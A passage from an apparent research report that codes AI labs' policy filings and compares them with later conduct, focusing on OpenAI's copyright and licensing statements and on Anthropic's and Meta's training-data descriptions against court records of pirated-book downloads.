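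*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) quotes filings instead of restating them. The researchers processed 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. Their software converts PDFs to text, removes headers and garbled pages, and divides the rest into paragraphs. A language model then labels the topics in each paragraph and must copy at least one exact quotation to support each label. The system keeps the output of every step, so a reader can trace a label back to the quotation, the paragraph and the original document. It produced 15,368 labels and 20,951 quotations. When the researchers searched for the quotations in the source paragraphs, allowing for small differences, they found 99.1% of them.

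That figure shows that the model rarely invented quotations, but not that the labels were right. Bertaglia and colleagues left a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work. They consider PDF conversion a bigger problem than the language model, because if the software reads straight across two columns, no later step can repair the text.

Their method of choosing paragraphs could also leave out useful parts of labs' filings. The software gives each paragraph a score that rises with its length and its share of letters and falls with its share of digits, and it does not pass paragraphs that score too low to the model. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that this works poorly for tables and itemised recommendations. A forecaster would want a line such as "Publish test results by 30 June 2027", but it could score low because it is short and has many digits. The software always keeps the 60 highest-scoring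 paragraphs, so the problem would mainly affect long documents.

Even an exact quotation can leave out a condition that changes its meaning. Bertaglia and colleagues told the model to choose the shortest passage that clearly supported the label, but a lab may support a policy in one sentence and add a condition in the next. A dataset of claims should therefore contain the quotation and the whole paragraph around it.

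### Coding a claim

The coding rules must be written before anyone looks at what the labs did. Otherwise, a coder may read a vague sentence as a promise because the lab broke it, or as a suggestion because they like the lab. Ideally, the people who code the claims do not also look up the conduct.

| Field | What the coder records | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | Description, plan or commitment, policy preference, legal position, or conditional warning | If a sentence contains two types, split it into two claims |
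| Strength of wording | Firm ("we will"), supportive ("we support") or tentative ("it could be appropriate") | If the lab uses both strong and weak wording for the same thing, choose the weaker |
| Condition | The exact words of any "if", "unless" or "provided that" | Look for conditions in the whole paragraph |
| Deadline | The date or event by which the claim should come true | If there is none, set a period in advance, such as three years |
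| Verdict | Matched, partly matched, contradicted or not testable | If no evidence turns up, choose "not testable", unless the conduct would have been public |
| Required by law | Whether a law later required the conduct, with the dates of adoption and entry into force | Record the verdict as usual, but analyse these claims separately |

The exception in the verdict rule covers acts that nobody could miss. If a lab promised to publish a model's weights by a certain date and no weights appeared, that is enough to show that it broke the promise. A promise to improve internal security is untestable because outsiders would see nothing whether or not the lab kept it. A claim is also untestable if its condition was never met, or if it is so vague that nearly any conduct would fit.

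The entry on legal requirements prevents labs from getting too much credit for conduct the law required. Suppose a lab tells an agency in 2023 that it will publish its safety tests, a law requiring publication passes in 2025 and takes effect in 2026, and the lab publishes its first results in 2026. The lab did what it said it would, but a lab that had opposed publication would have had to do the same. If the first results had appeared in 2024, they would be much better evidence that the lab had meant what it wrote. First results from late 2025 would be ambiguous, since the lab might have been preparing for the law.

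Two people should code the same claims independently to test whether the rules are clear. The percentage of claims they agree on is misleading, because two coders who each answer "yes" at random half the time will agree on about half the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement and the coders agree on 75%, kappa is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

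Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared harmful incidents involving AI with the risks companies had disclosed to investors in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. They wrote their codebook in advance and had a language model give a quotation and an explanation for every label. Agreement between the model and a human coder was high, with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents. A second, smaller model independently coded a sample and agreed well with the first on the type of risk, but less well on who had deployed the system. Checking with a second model is useful but can't replace checking with a human coder. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial language models give different assessments of policy texts depending on the model and the prompt.

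### An example: OpenAI on licensing

One of the best-known sentences in the accountability docket comes from OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), dated 12 June, which supported registration and licensing requirements for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" (general models that people can use for many different tasks). OpenAI added that such models may threaten public safety and that, "if they do", they should face proportionate accountability requirements. Two paragraphs later it wrote that developers "could be required to receive a license" for models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. It ended by noting many open questions about how licensing would work.

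Two careful coders could read this quite differently.

| Field | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI supports licensing for the most capable models after GPT-4 | OpenAI is open to licensing for future models that turn out to be dangerous |
| Claim type | Policy preference | Policy preference |
| Strength of wording | Supportive ("we support") | Tentative ("could be required") |
| Condition | None | The models have dangerous capabilities |
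| Deadline | None | None |

Suppose that two years later a legislator introduces a bill to license every model above a certain level of computing power, and OpenAI opposes it. Both coders could support their decisions with an exact quotation, but Coder A would probably decide that the company had contradicted its filing, while Coder B would say that the claim was not testable because nobody had shown that the models were dangerous enough to meet the condition.

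Altman's answers to the Senate, dated ten days later, help clarify the condition. They contain nearly the same sentence of support, but instead of "if they do", they describe the future models as likely to be more capable than earlier ones that had been shown to be safe. This suggests that OpenAI wanted a licence to be required before anyone had proved that a particular model was dangerous, which favours Coder A. Altman also wrote that licensees could have to assess the risks before deployment, which would be of little use if the licence applied only after somebody had found the danger.

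Coder B still has a point about the wording. OpenAI supported "the development of" licensing requirements, but only suggested what they might contain. Coders can extend the rule about splitting sentences to the whole passage and record two claims. The first is a policy preference in favour of licensing very capable future models. The second is a tentative list of possible features, including licences for developers, registration of large training runs and controls on companies that supply computing power. Opposing a bill because of one of these features would not contradict the first claim.

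This could make the broader claim impossible to contradict, because Altman listed the definition of the models and the burden on smaller firms among the unresolved issues, and a company can raise one of these against almost any bill. A reasonable rule is to check what else the company did. If it opposed the bill but proposed another form of licensing, the verdict is "partly matched". If it opposed several bills that fit its description and proposed no alternative, or campaigned against licensing in general, the verdict is "contradicted". A bill that would license only small or existing models does not test the claim. With these rules settled, a reader can judge whether OpenAI later backed licensing by its conduct, without having to debate the meaning of "future generations".

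### Matching claims to dated conduct

A filing usually doesn't contain the evidence for its own claims. Tran and colleagues found that the sources businesses cite are mostly websites, whereas universities cite research articles at about eight times the business rate. The researcher therefore has to look for evidence of conduct in model releases, contracts, court records and letters about bills.

Each piece of evidence needs the date when the conduct happened as well as the date when it was reported. If a newspaper reveals in 2025 that a lab stopped running a test in 2022, then a 2023 filing in which the lab said it still ran the test was false when it was filed. Allmendinger and colleagues had the same problem with incidents. They knew when the harm began for 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents in their main analysis, and used the date in the incident database for the other 865. They checked that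 their results held with either kind of date.

They also accounted for earlier disclosures by checking, for each incident, whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next report. The company had done both in 44.5% of cases and neither in 50%. It disclosed the risk for the first time after the incident in only 5.2% of cases.

A researcher studying labs can look for the claimed conduct both before and after the filing. If a lab was already publishing its safety tests and continued to do so, the claim was accurate but added nothing to the baseline forecast. If the lab started publishing only after the filing, the claim gave the forecaster new information. Checking only the conduct after the filing would not distinguish the two cases.

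Results also depend on how broad the categories are. Allmendinger and colleagues used 24 types of risk and found that companies had disclosed nothing of the relevant type in half of the cases. For the same reports, that share fell to 42% when they used seven broad areas and to 26% when they counted any mention of harm from AI. Similarly, a lab that asked for licensing and later supported a transparency bill has matched its filing if the category is "supports regulation", but not if it is "supports licensing". The researcher should choose the categories in advance and then test whether the results hold with broader or narrower ones.

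### Scoring when evidence is missing

The closest model for the final step is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had its models tested by outsiders, and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

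Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and each had to provide a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Companies earned a point in about half of all cases, so the researchers would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, and kappa was probably close to 0.5. This is much lower than the agreement on AI incidents. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague commitments, such as "advancing privacy", and to the varying detail of the companies' documents. Claims from filings are often just as vague, so a similar level of disagreement is likely at first.

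A few decisions can also change the results noticeably. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% for the commitment to protect model weights from theft, but the detailed results give 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed table. Such discrepancies are a good reason to publish every verdict with its evidence, as Wang and colleagues did, so that readers can find them and work out their effect.

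The method's main weakness is that a company scored zero whenever the researchers found no public proof that it had kept its promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, according to the summary. Some may have had good security but preferred not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. They defend their choice by arguing that companies should be able to show they have kept public promises. That standard is fair for holding companies to account, but a forecaster wants to know what the companies did, and the scores partly measure how much they published.

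Some scores were too generous. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that could produce either. Under the coding rules above, those cases would be "not testable" because the condition for the promise never arose. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something else that conflicted with the promise. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. "Partly matched" would suit such a case better than a yes or a no.

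If the researcher leaves out untestable claims, a secretive lab can get a high score from the few things it chose to reveal. Suppose a lab has made 20 claims, of which 8 match its conduct, 2 contradict it and 10 can't be tested with public evidence. The lab scores 80% if the researcher ignores the untestable claims and 40% if they count as failures. The true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if the lab's conduct contradicted all 10 untestable claims, to 90%, if it matched them all. A forecaster should see the whole range, which may be too wide to support any conclusion about the reliability of a lab that publishes little.

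## Did filings on copyright foretell how labs would train, license and litigate?

OpenAI's comment to the patent office is one of the earliest filings in which a lab defended its use of other people's work, and it can now be compared with nearly seven years of conduct. The comment is undated, but OpenAI cited a November 2019 paper in it and the docket closed on 10 January 2020, so the company most likely sent it between those dates. The News/Media Alliance (2023), a trade group for American publishers, cited it as a 2019 filing.

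### OpenAI's argument

American courts weigh four factors when somebody claims fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI considered the first and last the most important, and argued that both supported treating training as fair use.

When courts weigh the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new instead of replacing the original. OpenAI pointed out that people make books and songs for others to enjoy, whereas it copied them so that a program could learn patterns across a large collection. It called this copying "non-expressive", a term it borrowed from the legal scholar Matthew Sag. It argued that training was so transformative that it hardly mattered whether the developer made money from the result.

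OpenAI spent little time on the second factor, which can depend on whether a work is fiction and rarely decides a case. The third was harder because training sets often contain whole works. OpenAI argued that courts care about how much of a work the public sees, and that the public would not read the training set. To show why it needed so much text, it included a graph of error rates falling as training data grew. On the fourth factor, it argued that authors lost no human readers because only machines read the training set.

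OpenAI then compared training with search tools that courts had approved. In the closest case, *Authors Guild v. Google*, Google had scanned tens of millions of books without permission and shown users short snippets. OpenAI argued that training was more transformative, because a search engine leads people to particular works while a model generates new ones. It therefore expected future courts to "straightforwardly deem any challenged training to be non-expressive fair use".

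OpenAI's argument depends on separating training from what the model later produces. OpenAI wrote that well-constructed systems generally do not reproduce substantial parts of their training text, and that an author could bring an ordinary infringement suit if one did. Website owners could turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not open. If models took work away from authors without infringing their copyright, OpenAI thought the government should address the loss through taxes and redistribution.

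The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, attacked this separation in its 2023 reply comments to the Copyright Office. In one of the cases OpenAI had relied on, a search engine copied photographs, shrank them and displayed the small versions. The court judged the purpose of displaying them, not of shrinking them. By the same reasoning, the alliance argued, courts should consider an image generator's purpose, which is to make pictures that may compete with the originals. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) takes a position between the two. The Office wanted courts to consider each stage of development separately, but also wrote that training is rarely the ultimate purpose and that the overall use matters.

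### What a reader could have predicted in early 2020

In early 2020, the filing added little to what OpenAI's past conduct already suggested about training, except the defence the company would use if sued. The filing was more useful for predicting products. OpenAI described itself as a research company and had no commercial products yet, but it took care to argue that commercial AI systems could qualify for fair use. It also listed what it expected models like GPT-2 to do eventually, including completing software code, helping people write, generating art and acting as digital assistants. By the end of 2022 it had released models that did all four.

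A reader of OpenAI's filing would not have predicted that the company would pay publishers, since the filing did not mention licences. They would also have underestimated the opposition unless they read the rest of the docket. On 10 January 2020 the News Media Alliance (2020), a publishers' group, told the patent office that unlicensed training on news was an existential threat to the industry. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Filings by a lab's opponents can thus improve a forecast of its legal troubles, even though the opponents know little about its plans.

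Nobody could have known in 2020 how the law would change. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a magazine's use of Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph. The Court decided that new expression does not by itself make a use transformative, especially if the new work serves much the same purpose as the original. OpenAI had relied on older cases in which a transformative purpose outweighed a commercial one, and the Copyright Alliance argued that labs could no longer count on such cases.

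The filing also helped OpenAI's opponents. In it, OpenAI wrote that training "necessarily involves first making copies of the data to be analyzed". Four years later the News/Media Alliance quoted this to the Copyright Office as confirmation that training involves copying, which is one of the first things an author must prove in an infringement suit.

### The 2023 filings

When the U.S. Copyright Office asked about training in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the image-generator maker Stability AI defended it as fair use, and Microsoft opposed any duty to obtain consent. OpenAI had taken the same legal position in 2019, in the GPT-2 era, when it warned that a ruling against training would shrink datasets and make models worse. The Copyright Office reports that by 2023, after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI also considered licensing every copyrighted work on the internet "effectively impossible". Microsoft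 thought developers could not license enough data even when they knew who owned each work. Meta argued that nobody could trace who wrote online reviews and other casual writing, and that a fair royalty for any single work would be "incredibly small". Stability AI doubted that generative AI would be possible without fair use.

OpenAI repeated the argument in Britain in December 2023, when it told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in written evidence that nobody could train the leading models of the day without copyrighted material. 273 Ventures has trained a language model for legal work on text it had legally cleared, and Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on pictures it was allowed to use. Neither is a general model of the kind OpenAI was describing, so they do not refute its claim.

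Adobe's case shows that a fair use argument is weak evidence of a company's plans. Adobe told the Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works is transformative, much as OpenAI had, but it trained Firefly on licensed images. Its business was a better guide, because it owns a library of stock images and sells software to artists, who might resent a generator trained on their work without permission. When companies with such different practices make the same legal argument, the argument's likelihood ratio as evidence of those practices is close to 1.

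The labs' contracts are better evidence than their filings that they believed their own legal arguments. Between September and November 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to cover certain business customers' legal costs if those customers were sued for copyright infringement over their use of the company's AI tools. The promise helped sales, but a lab that expected to lose in court would have expected it to be expensive.

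Some employees disagreed with their company's position. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team at Stability AI, resigned in November 2023 because he did not accept that training on copyrighted works is fair use. The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) quote his explanation. He later founded Fairly Trained, which certifies models whose developers used no copyrighted work without a licence. Stability AI did not change its view, so his resignation would have been a poor reason to expect the company to act differently.

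### Do models reproduce their training text?

OpenAI's statement that well-constructed models generally do not reproduce their training text was a claim about how the technology works, so researchers could test it. In its 2023 filing the company went further, writing that models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and called memorisation a rare bug. Google wrote that no copy of the training data is present in the model. A month later, researchers mostly from Google DeepMind published an experiment in which they told ChatGPT to repeat a word forever and it produced long passages copied from websites. The News/Media Alliance cited the experiment in its reply comments.

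Meta cited a study that found a memorisation rate of about 1% in one language model. The U.S. Copyright Office thought this might not be trivial, because that model's training set contained over 200 million documents. The Office also gave an example of how a model can retain a text without storing it as text. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20% and each later word more than 90%. Those words are unlikely to follow one another in ordinary English, so the model must have learned the sentence itself.

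Judges have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model did not store the pictures it had learned from. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics.

OpenAI's wording from 2019 has held up better than its wording from 2023, because "well-constructed" and "generally" allow for exceptions. Those words also make the claim hard to disprove. If a critic produces a hundred copied passages, the company can still reply that such passages are rare or that the model was flawed.

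### Opt-outs and a promised tool

In 2019 OpenAI noted only that website owners could use robots.txt. In August 2023 it named its crawler GPTBot and explained how to block it, so a website could refuse OpenAI without disappearing from search engines. It described this to the Copyright Office as a simple way to opt out. OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), a letter recording a meeting with the Office's staff, adds that the company avoided websites known for piracy and those it knew had paywalls.

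Rights holders were not satisfied with robots.txt. The file works only if crawlers follow it, and authors cannot edit it on websites they don't own. It also has no effect on models that have already been trained. OpenAI announced GPTBot five months after it released GPT-4, so even a newspaper that blocked the crawler that day could not have kept its articles out of that model.

At the meeting, on 28 May 2024, OpenAI described a more ambitious answer called Media Manager, a tool that would recognise a work wherever it appeared online and let the owner decide whether OpenAI could use it for training. The company planned to launch it in early 2025 and offer it worldwide, but it did not launch in that period. Few plans in these filings are as easy to check, since this one had a name, a function and a date.

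OpenAI may have been sincere and underestimated how difficult it is to recognise every picture, song and text on the internet. But the tool would have reduced the data available for training, and no customers were waiting to pay for it, so OpenAI lost little by missing the date.

In its consultation of 2024–25, the British government preferred to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the rights holder had opted out. *Politico* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI and Google had both rejected the plan, although OpenAI already offered an opt-out through GPTBot. OpenAI preferred a broad exception that would let developers train without permission, and argued that opt-outs had been hard to put into practice in the EU. A forecast that OpenAI would support the British proposal because of GPTBot would therefore have been wrong. A company that offers a voluntary opt-out decides what it covers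 and can change the terms later. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that several commenters in its own docket also praised voluntary opt-outs without asking for a law.

### Does buying licences contradict a claim of fair use?

OpenAI bought the right to train on part of the Associated Press's text archive in July 2023, three months before it told the Copyright Office that it could not license everything. It also licensed images from Shutterstock. It then signed agreements with Axel Springer in December 2023, the *Financial Times* in April 2024, News Corp in May and Condé Nast in August. Other labs also bought content. For example, Google made a deal with Reddit in February 2024 that Reuters reported was worth about $60 million a year.

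The companies kept most of the prices secret. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the agreement signed by its parent, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Some sellers have given totals for all their customers. According to press reports cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, and the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from its deals.

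OpenAI told the Copyright Office why it would pay for data even if training is fair use. It said it pays for material that is not public, such as archives and metadata, and for uses that go beyond fair use, such as displaying long excerpts in answer to a question. It does not enter partnerships "solely for publicly available data", and it added that such partnerships could never supply enough data to train an advanced model.

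The known deals fit this account reasonably well. The Associated Press sold access to an archive, and Condé Nast's articles appear in OpenAI's products with credit to the magazine. A careful reader of the 2019 filing might have foreseen deals like Condé Nast's, because OpenAI had defended copying entire works on the grounds that the public would not be able to read them. That defence no longer works when a product displays long passages.

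Rights holders see the licensing deals as proof that labs can and should pay. The Association of American Publishers called it a well-established principle that companies license what they do not own, and pointed to existing royalty systems for music, literature and news. Each new deal also makes it easier to prove in court that a market for licences exists or is likely to develop, in which case a judge can count lost licence fees as harm under the fourth fair use factor. The computer scientist Katherine Lee and her co-authors told the Copyright Office that this reasoning is circular, because no such market can develop if the copying is fair use.

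OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to describe its purchases as something other than payment for ordinary training, and outsiders can't read most of the contracts to check. Shutterstock's chief executive gave a slightly different account, saying AI companies wanted images from its library that had good descriptions and were "legally obtained". Good descriptions are the kind of metadata OpenAI mentioned, but the wish for legally obtained images suggests that some buyers were less sure of fair use than the labs' filings imply, although he did not say which buyers.

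A company can expect to win a lawsuit and still pay to avoid one. Buying licences would contradict a lab's legal position only if the lab also gave that position up, for instance by training only on licensed material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. The licensing deals are stronger evidence against the claim that licensing is impossible. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that direct licensing is promising for owners of large, well-organised catalogues, such as news outlets, record companies and stock photo agencies, but that nobody has shown it can meet every need.

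### The law in late 2026

In court, the labs have mostly repeated the arguments in their filings. TechSpot reported in 2025 that OpenAI and other defendants were arguing that AI transforms copyrighted works and does not directly replace them. When the *New York Times* presented near-copies of its articles that ChatGPT had produced, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts. This was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 advice that infringing outputs should be handled through ordinary lawsuits, with the usual defences available to developers.

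The judges have been less predictable. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that two California judges accepted fair use in June 2025, in cases against Meta and Anthropic, though one of them wrote that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic later settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, as a lower court had in February 2025. ROSS had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The Third Circuit distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*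 (Authors Alliance, 2026).

Much of the remaining disagreement is about sales that authors lose to competing machine-written works, a harm that OpenAI had tried to keep out of copyright law. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example that if thousands of machine-written romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from, even if it copied none of them. The judge in the Meta case took this harm seriously but found that the authors had not presented enough evidence of it. The judge in the Anthropic case did not think that copyright protects authors from such competition. In a 2019 footnote, OpenAI had quoted the relevant standard, under which courts consider what would happen to the market if everybody did what the defendant did, but it still treated authors' lost income as a matter for the tax system.

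OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to that idea in a 2021 essay, proposing taxes on large companies and land to fund a yearly distribution to every adult citizen. An essay commits a company to very little, so it is weaker evidence than support for a tax bill would be. OpenAI has asked the authorities more persistently to settle the fair use question, most prominently in its 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan.

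The table includes OpenAI's prediction about the courts, although it concerns the conduct of judges and not of the lab.

| Claim | Date of filing | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on protected works is fair use (OpenAI) | 2019–20, repeated 2023 | OpenAI continued to train on them and made the same argument in court | Matched |
| Courts will "straightforwardly" agree (OpenAI) | 2019–20 | Judges have disagreed, and the main question is still open | Contradicted |
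| Well-constructed models generally do not reproduce training text (OpenAI) | 2019–20 | Researchers extracted long passages, but reported rates are low | Partly matched |
| Ordinary suits should deal with infringing outputs (OpenAI) | 2019–20 | OpenAI contests such suits with the usual defences | Matched |
| Taxes and redistribution should deal with lost income (OpenAI) | 2019–20 | Altman proposed such taxes in an essay | Partly matched |
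| The authorities should settle the fair use question (OpenAI) | 2019–20 | OpenAI asked the government for this again in 2025 | Matched |
| Developers cannot license all the data they need (OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft) | 2023 | Labs licensed some large catalogues but did not stop using unlicensed work | Partly matched |
| OpenAI does not enter partnerships solely for public data | 2024 | Known deals fit, but most contracts are secret | Not testable |
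| OpenAI plans to launch Media Manager in early 2025 | 2024 | It did not launch the tool by then | Contradicted |

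## How accurately did filings describe the data that labs were using?

When labs described their training data to the Copyright Office in 2023, outsiders had almost no way to check the descriptions. Lawsuits by authors have since made public some of Anthropic's and Meta's internal messages and download records, so outsiders can now compare those two labs' descriptions with evidence from before the labs filed.

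### What Anthropic told the Copyright Office

In Question 6 of its notice, the U.S. Copyright Office asked what kinds of copyright-protected material developers train on, and how they collect and curate it. Follow-up questions covered where developers get their datasets, how much they license, and whether they keep the material after training.

Anthropic (2023) replied on 30 October. It restated the question as "What materials are used to train LLMs [large language models]?", dropping the references to copyright and collection. It then listed four sources of training data for its model Claude: publicly available information on the internet as of December 2022, non-public datasets obtained commercially from third parties, data from users and hired contractors, and data Anthropic generated itself.

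Anthropic also wrote that the crawler it used to collect web pages followed industry practice on robots.txt, was easy for website owners to identify, and did not open password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to block automated visitors. It said it conducted "legal and ethical diligence" on the data it used. It did not say whether it kept training material afterwards, and it mentioned books only in a footnote about how many are out of print. The Office had told commenters they could skip questions, so Anthropic broke no rule by doing so.

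### What Anthropic had downloaded

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the company's purchases and downloads in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

| Date | Source | Books |
|---|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3, a collection of pirated books | 196,640 |
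| June 2021 | Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | at least 5 million copies |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), another pirate library | at least 2 million copies |
| From 2024, after the filing | Print books, bought and scanned | millions |

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3 and LibGen knowing they contained pirated copies. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". For legal reasons, Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, but it kept them all. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. Turvey briefly contacted publishers about licences, then bought print copies in bulk. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

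Alsup wrote this account before any trial. Because Anthropic had asked him to rule early, he had to resolve factual doubts in the authors' favour. But Anthropic did not deny downloading the pirate libraries, and argued that this was justified because it needed the books for training.

### Checking the filing statement by statement

Anyone could download the pirate libraries, so they fit the phrase "publicly available information on the Internet", but most readers would probably have thought of web pages. Whether the phrase concealed anything about Claude depends on which models Anthropic trained on the pirated books. Alsup found that Anthropic had used parts of all three collections to train various models. But in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Both accounts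 can be true if Anthropic used books from those two collections only in models it never released commercially.

Outsiders cannot determine how accurately filings described the data that labs were using. Judge Alsup complained that Anthropic had resisted showing which copies it trained on and had taken back a spreadsheet listing the contents of its training sets. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* also calls the use of the pirated files in training unclear. Anthropic's statement in the settlement does not mention Books3.

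The filing was incomplete either way. The Office had asked what material developers use to train "AI models", and Anthropic answered only for Claude. Its sentence about the public internet may have been literally true, but readers could not tell from it that the company had trained any model on pirated books. The verdict is "partly matched".

The order contains little about the other three sources, so the filing's descriptions of them can't be tested. The print books aren't evidence that the filing was inaccurate, because Anthropic started buying them after it was filed.

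The statements about crawling can't be tested either, because the lawsuit was about books. They applied only to data that Anthropic obtained "by crawling public web pages", which doesn't include downloading a ready-made pirate library. A reader who assumed that Anthropic took the same care with all its data collection would have been wrong, although Anthropic never claimed that it did.

The statement about diligence is also "partly matched", though it is harder to judge. The company did consider the legal risk of pirated books, and diligence could explain its growing reluctance to train on them. But most readers would expect legal and ethical diligence to stop a company from collecting books it knows are pirated, or at least to make it delete them.

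Later in the filing, Anthropic wrote that it complied with "best practices in collecting and selecting what data we use for development". This is the least defensible sentence because, on an ordinary reading, Anthropic's conduct contradicted it. The company had knowingly collected millions of pirated books and used some of them to develop models. It could reply that it was describing its practice in October 2023, 15 months after the last of the pirate downloads in the order. But in the same filing it dated the data behind the then-current Claude to before early 2023, so the claim also covered earlier practice.

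Anthropic's description of its safeguards was better supported. The company told the Office that it filtered Claude's outputs to stop users from extracting training text. Alsup confirmed that extra software stood between users and the model, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. Music Business Worldwide's *What Universal Music Group really thinks about generative AI and copyright law* reports that music publishers were making a separate case against Anthropic at the time of the filing, so the authors' case does not show that the filters worked for every kind of text.

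Anthropic also wrote that models could memorise parts of their training data in "more limited circumstances". According to an exhibit that Alsup quoted, the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". The exhibit counts against the filing, but Alsup did not decide how common memorisation was. He assumed for the sake of argument that the plaintiffs were right about it.

This does not prove that the filing was insincere. Mann and Amodei knew where the books came from, but the order does not establish what the lawyers who wrote the filing knew.

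### The settlement and Anthropic's explanation

Alsup accepted that training on the books and scanning the print copies were fair use, but not that Anthropic could keep a permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic had argued that the library was just a step in training. For the purposes of the motion, it conceded bad faith in acquiring the copies but argued that this should not affect the fair use analysis.

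A judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). It covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, before lawyers' fees, far fewer than seven million, partly because the class included only books with a standard identification number and a timely American copyright registration. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them, but it can keep its scans. The authors gave up claims about past copying of the listed books but can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025.

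Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told the *Washington Post* that the company had settled over how it acquired some materials, not over whether it could train on them. This is consistent with the company's filing, which defended the legality of training and did not discuss acquiring materials from pirate libraries.

Anthropic was also secretive about its lawful purchases. The *Washington Post* report excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes an internal planning document on the scanning project: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." A court later approved that scanning. A lab's silence about a data source is therefore weak evidence that the source is illegal, because labs also hide legal sources.

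### Meta's filing and the Kadrey record

Meta, which filed on the same day as Anthropic, told the Office that its models had to take in huge amounts of content that "cannot reasonably be individually licensed", a passage the Copyright Alliance quoted in its reply. According to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, Meta also said that deals with individual rights holders would cover only a "minuscule fraction" of the data it needed. Its example was online reviews by untraceable authors.

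The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors had sued Meta a few months earlier. The court order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) dates Meta's first download of LibGen to October 2022, a year before the filing. The plaintiffs argued that Meta used this copy only to test whether the books made good training data, and that it compared later downloads with publishers' catalogues to see whether licences were still worth pursuing.

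Meta had in fact tried to buy licences for books. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* recounts that talks with publishers stalled in spring 2023 and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg then approved the use of unlicensed material. Meta took books from LibGen and Anna's Archive, which Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes as a combination of several pirate libraries. The downloads included at least 666 copies of the suing authors' books. PPC Land's *Court rules Meta used copyrighted books legally for AI training* reports that the downloads continued until early 2024, after Meta had filed its comment.

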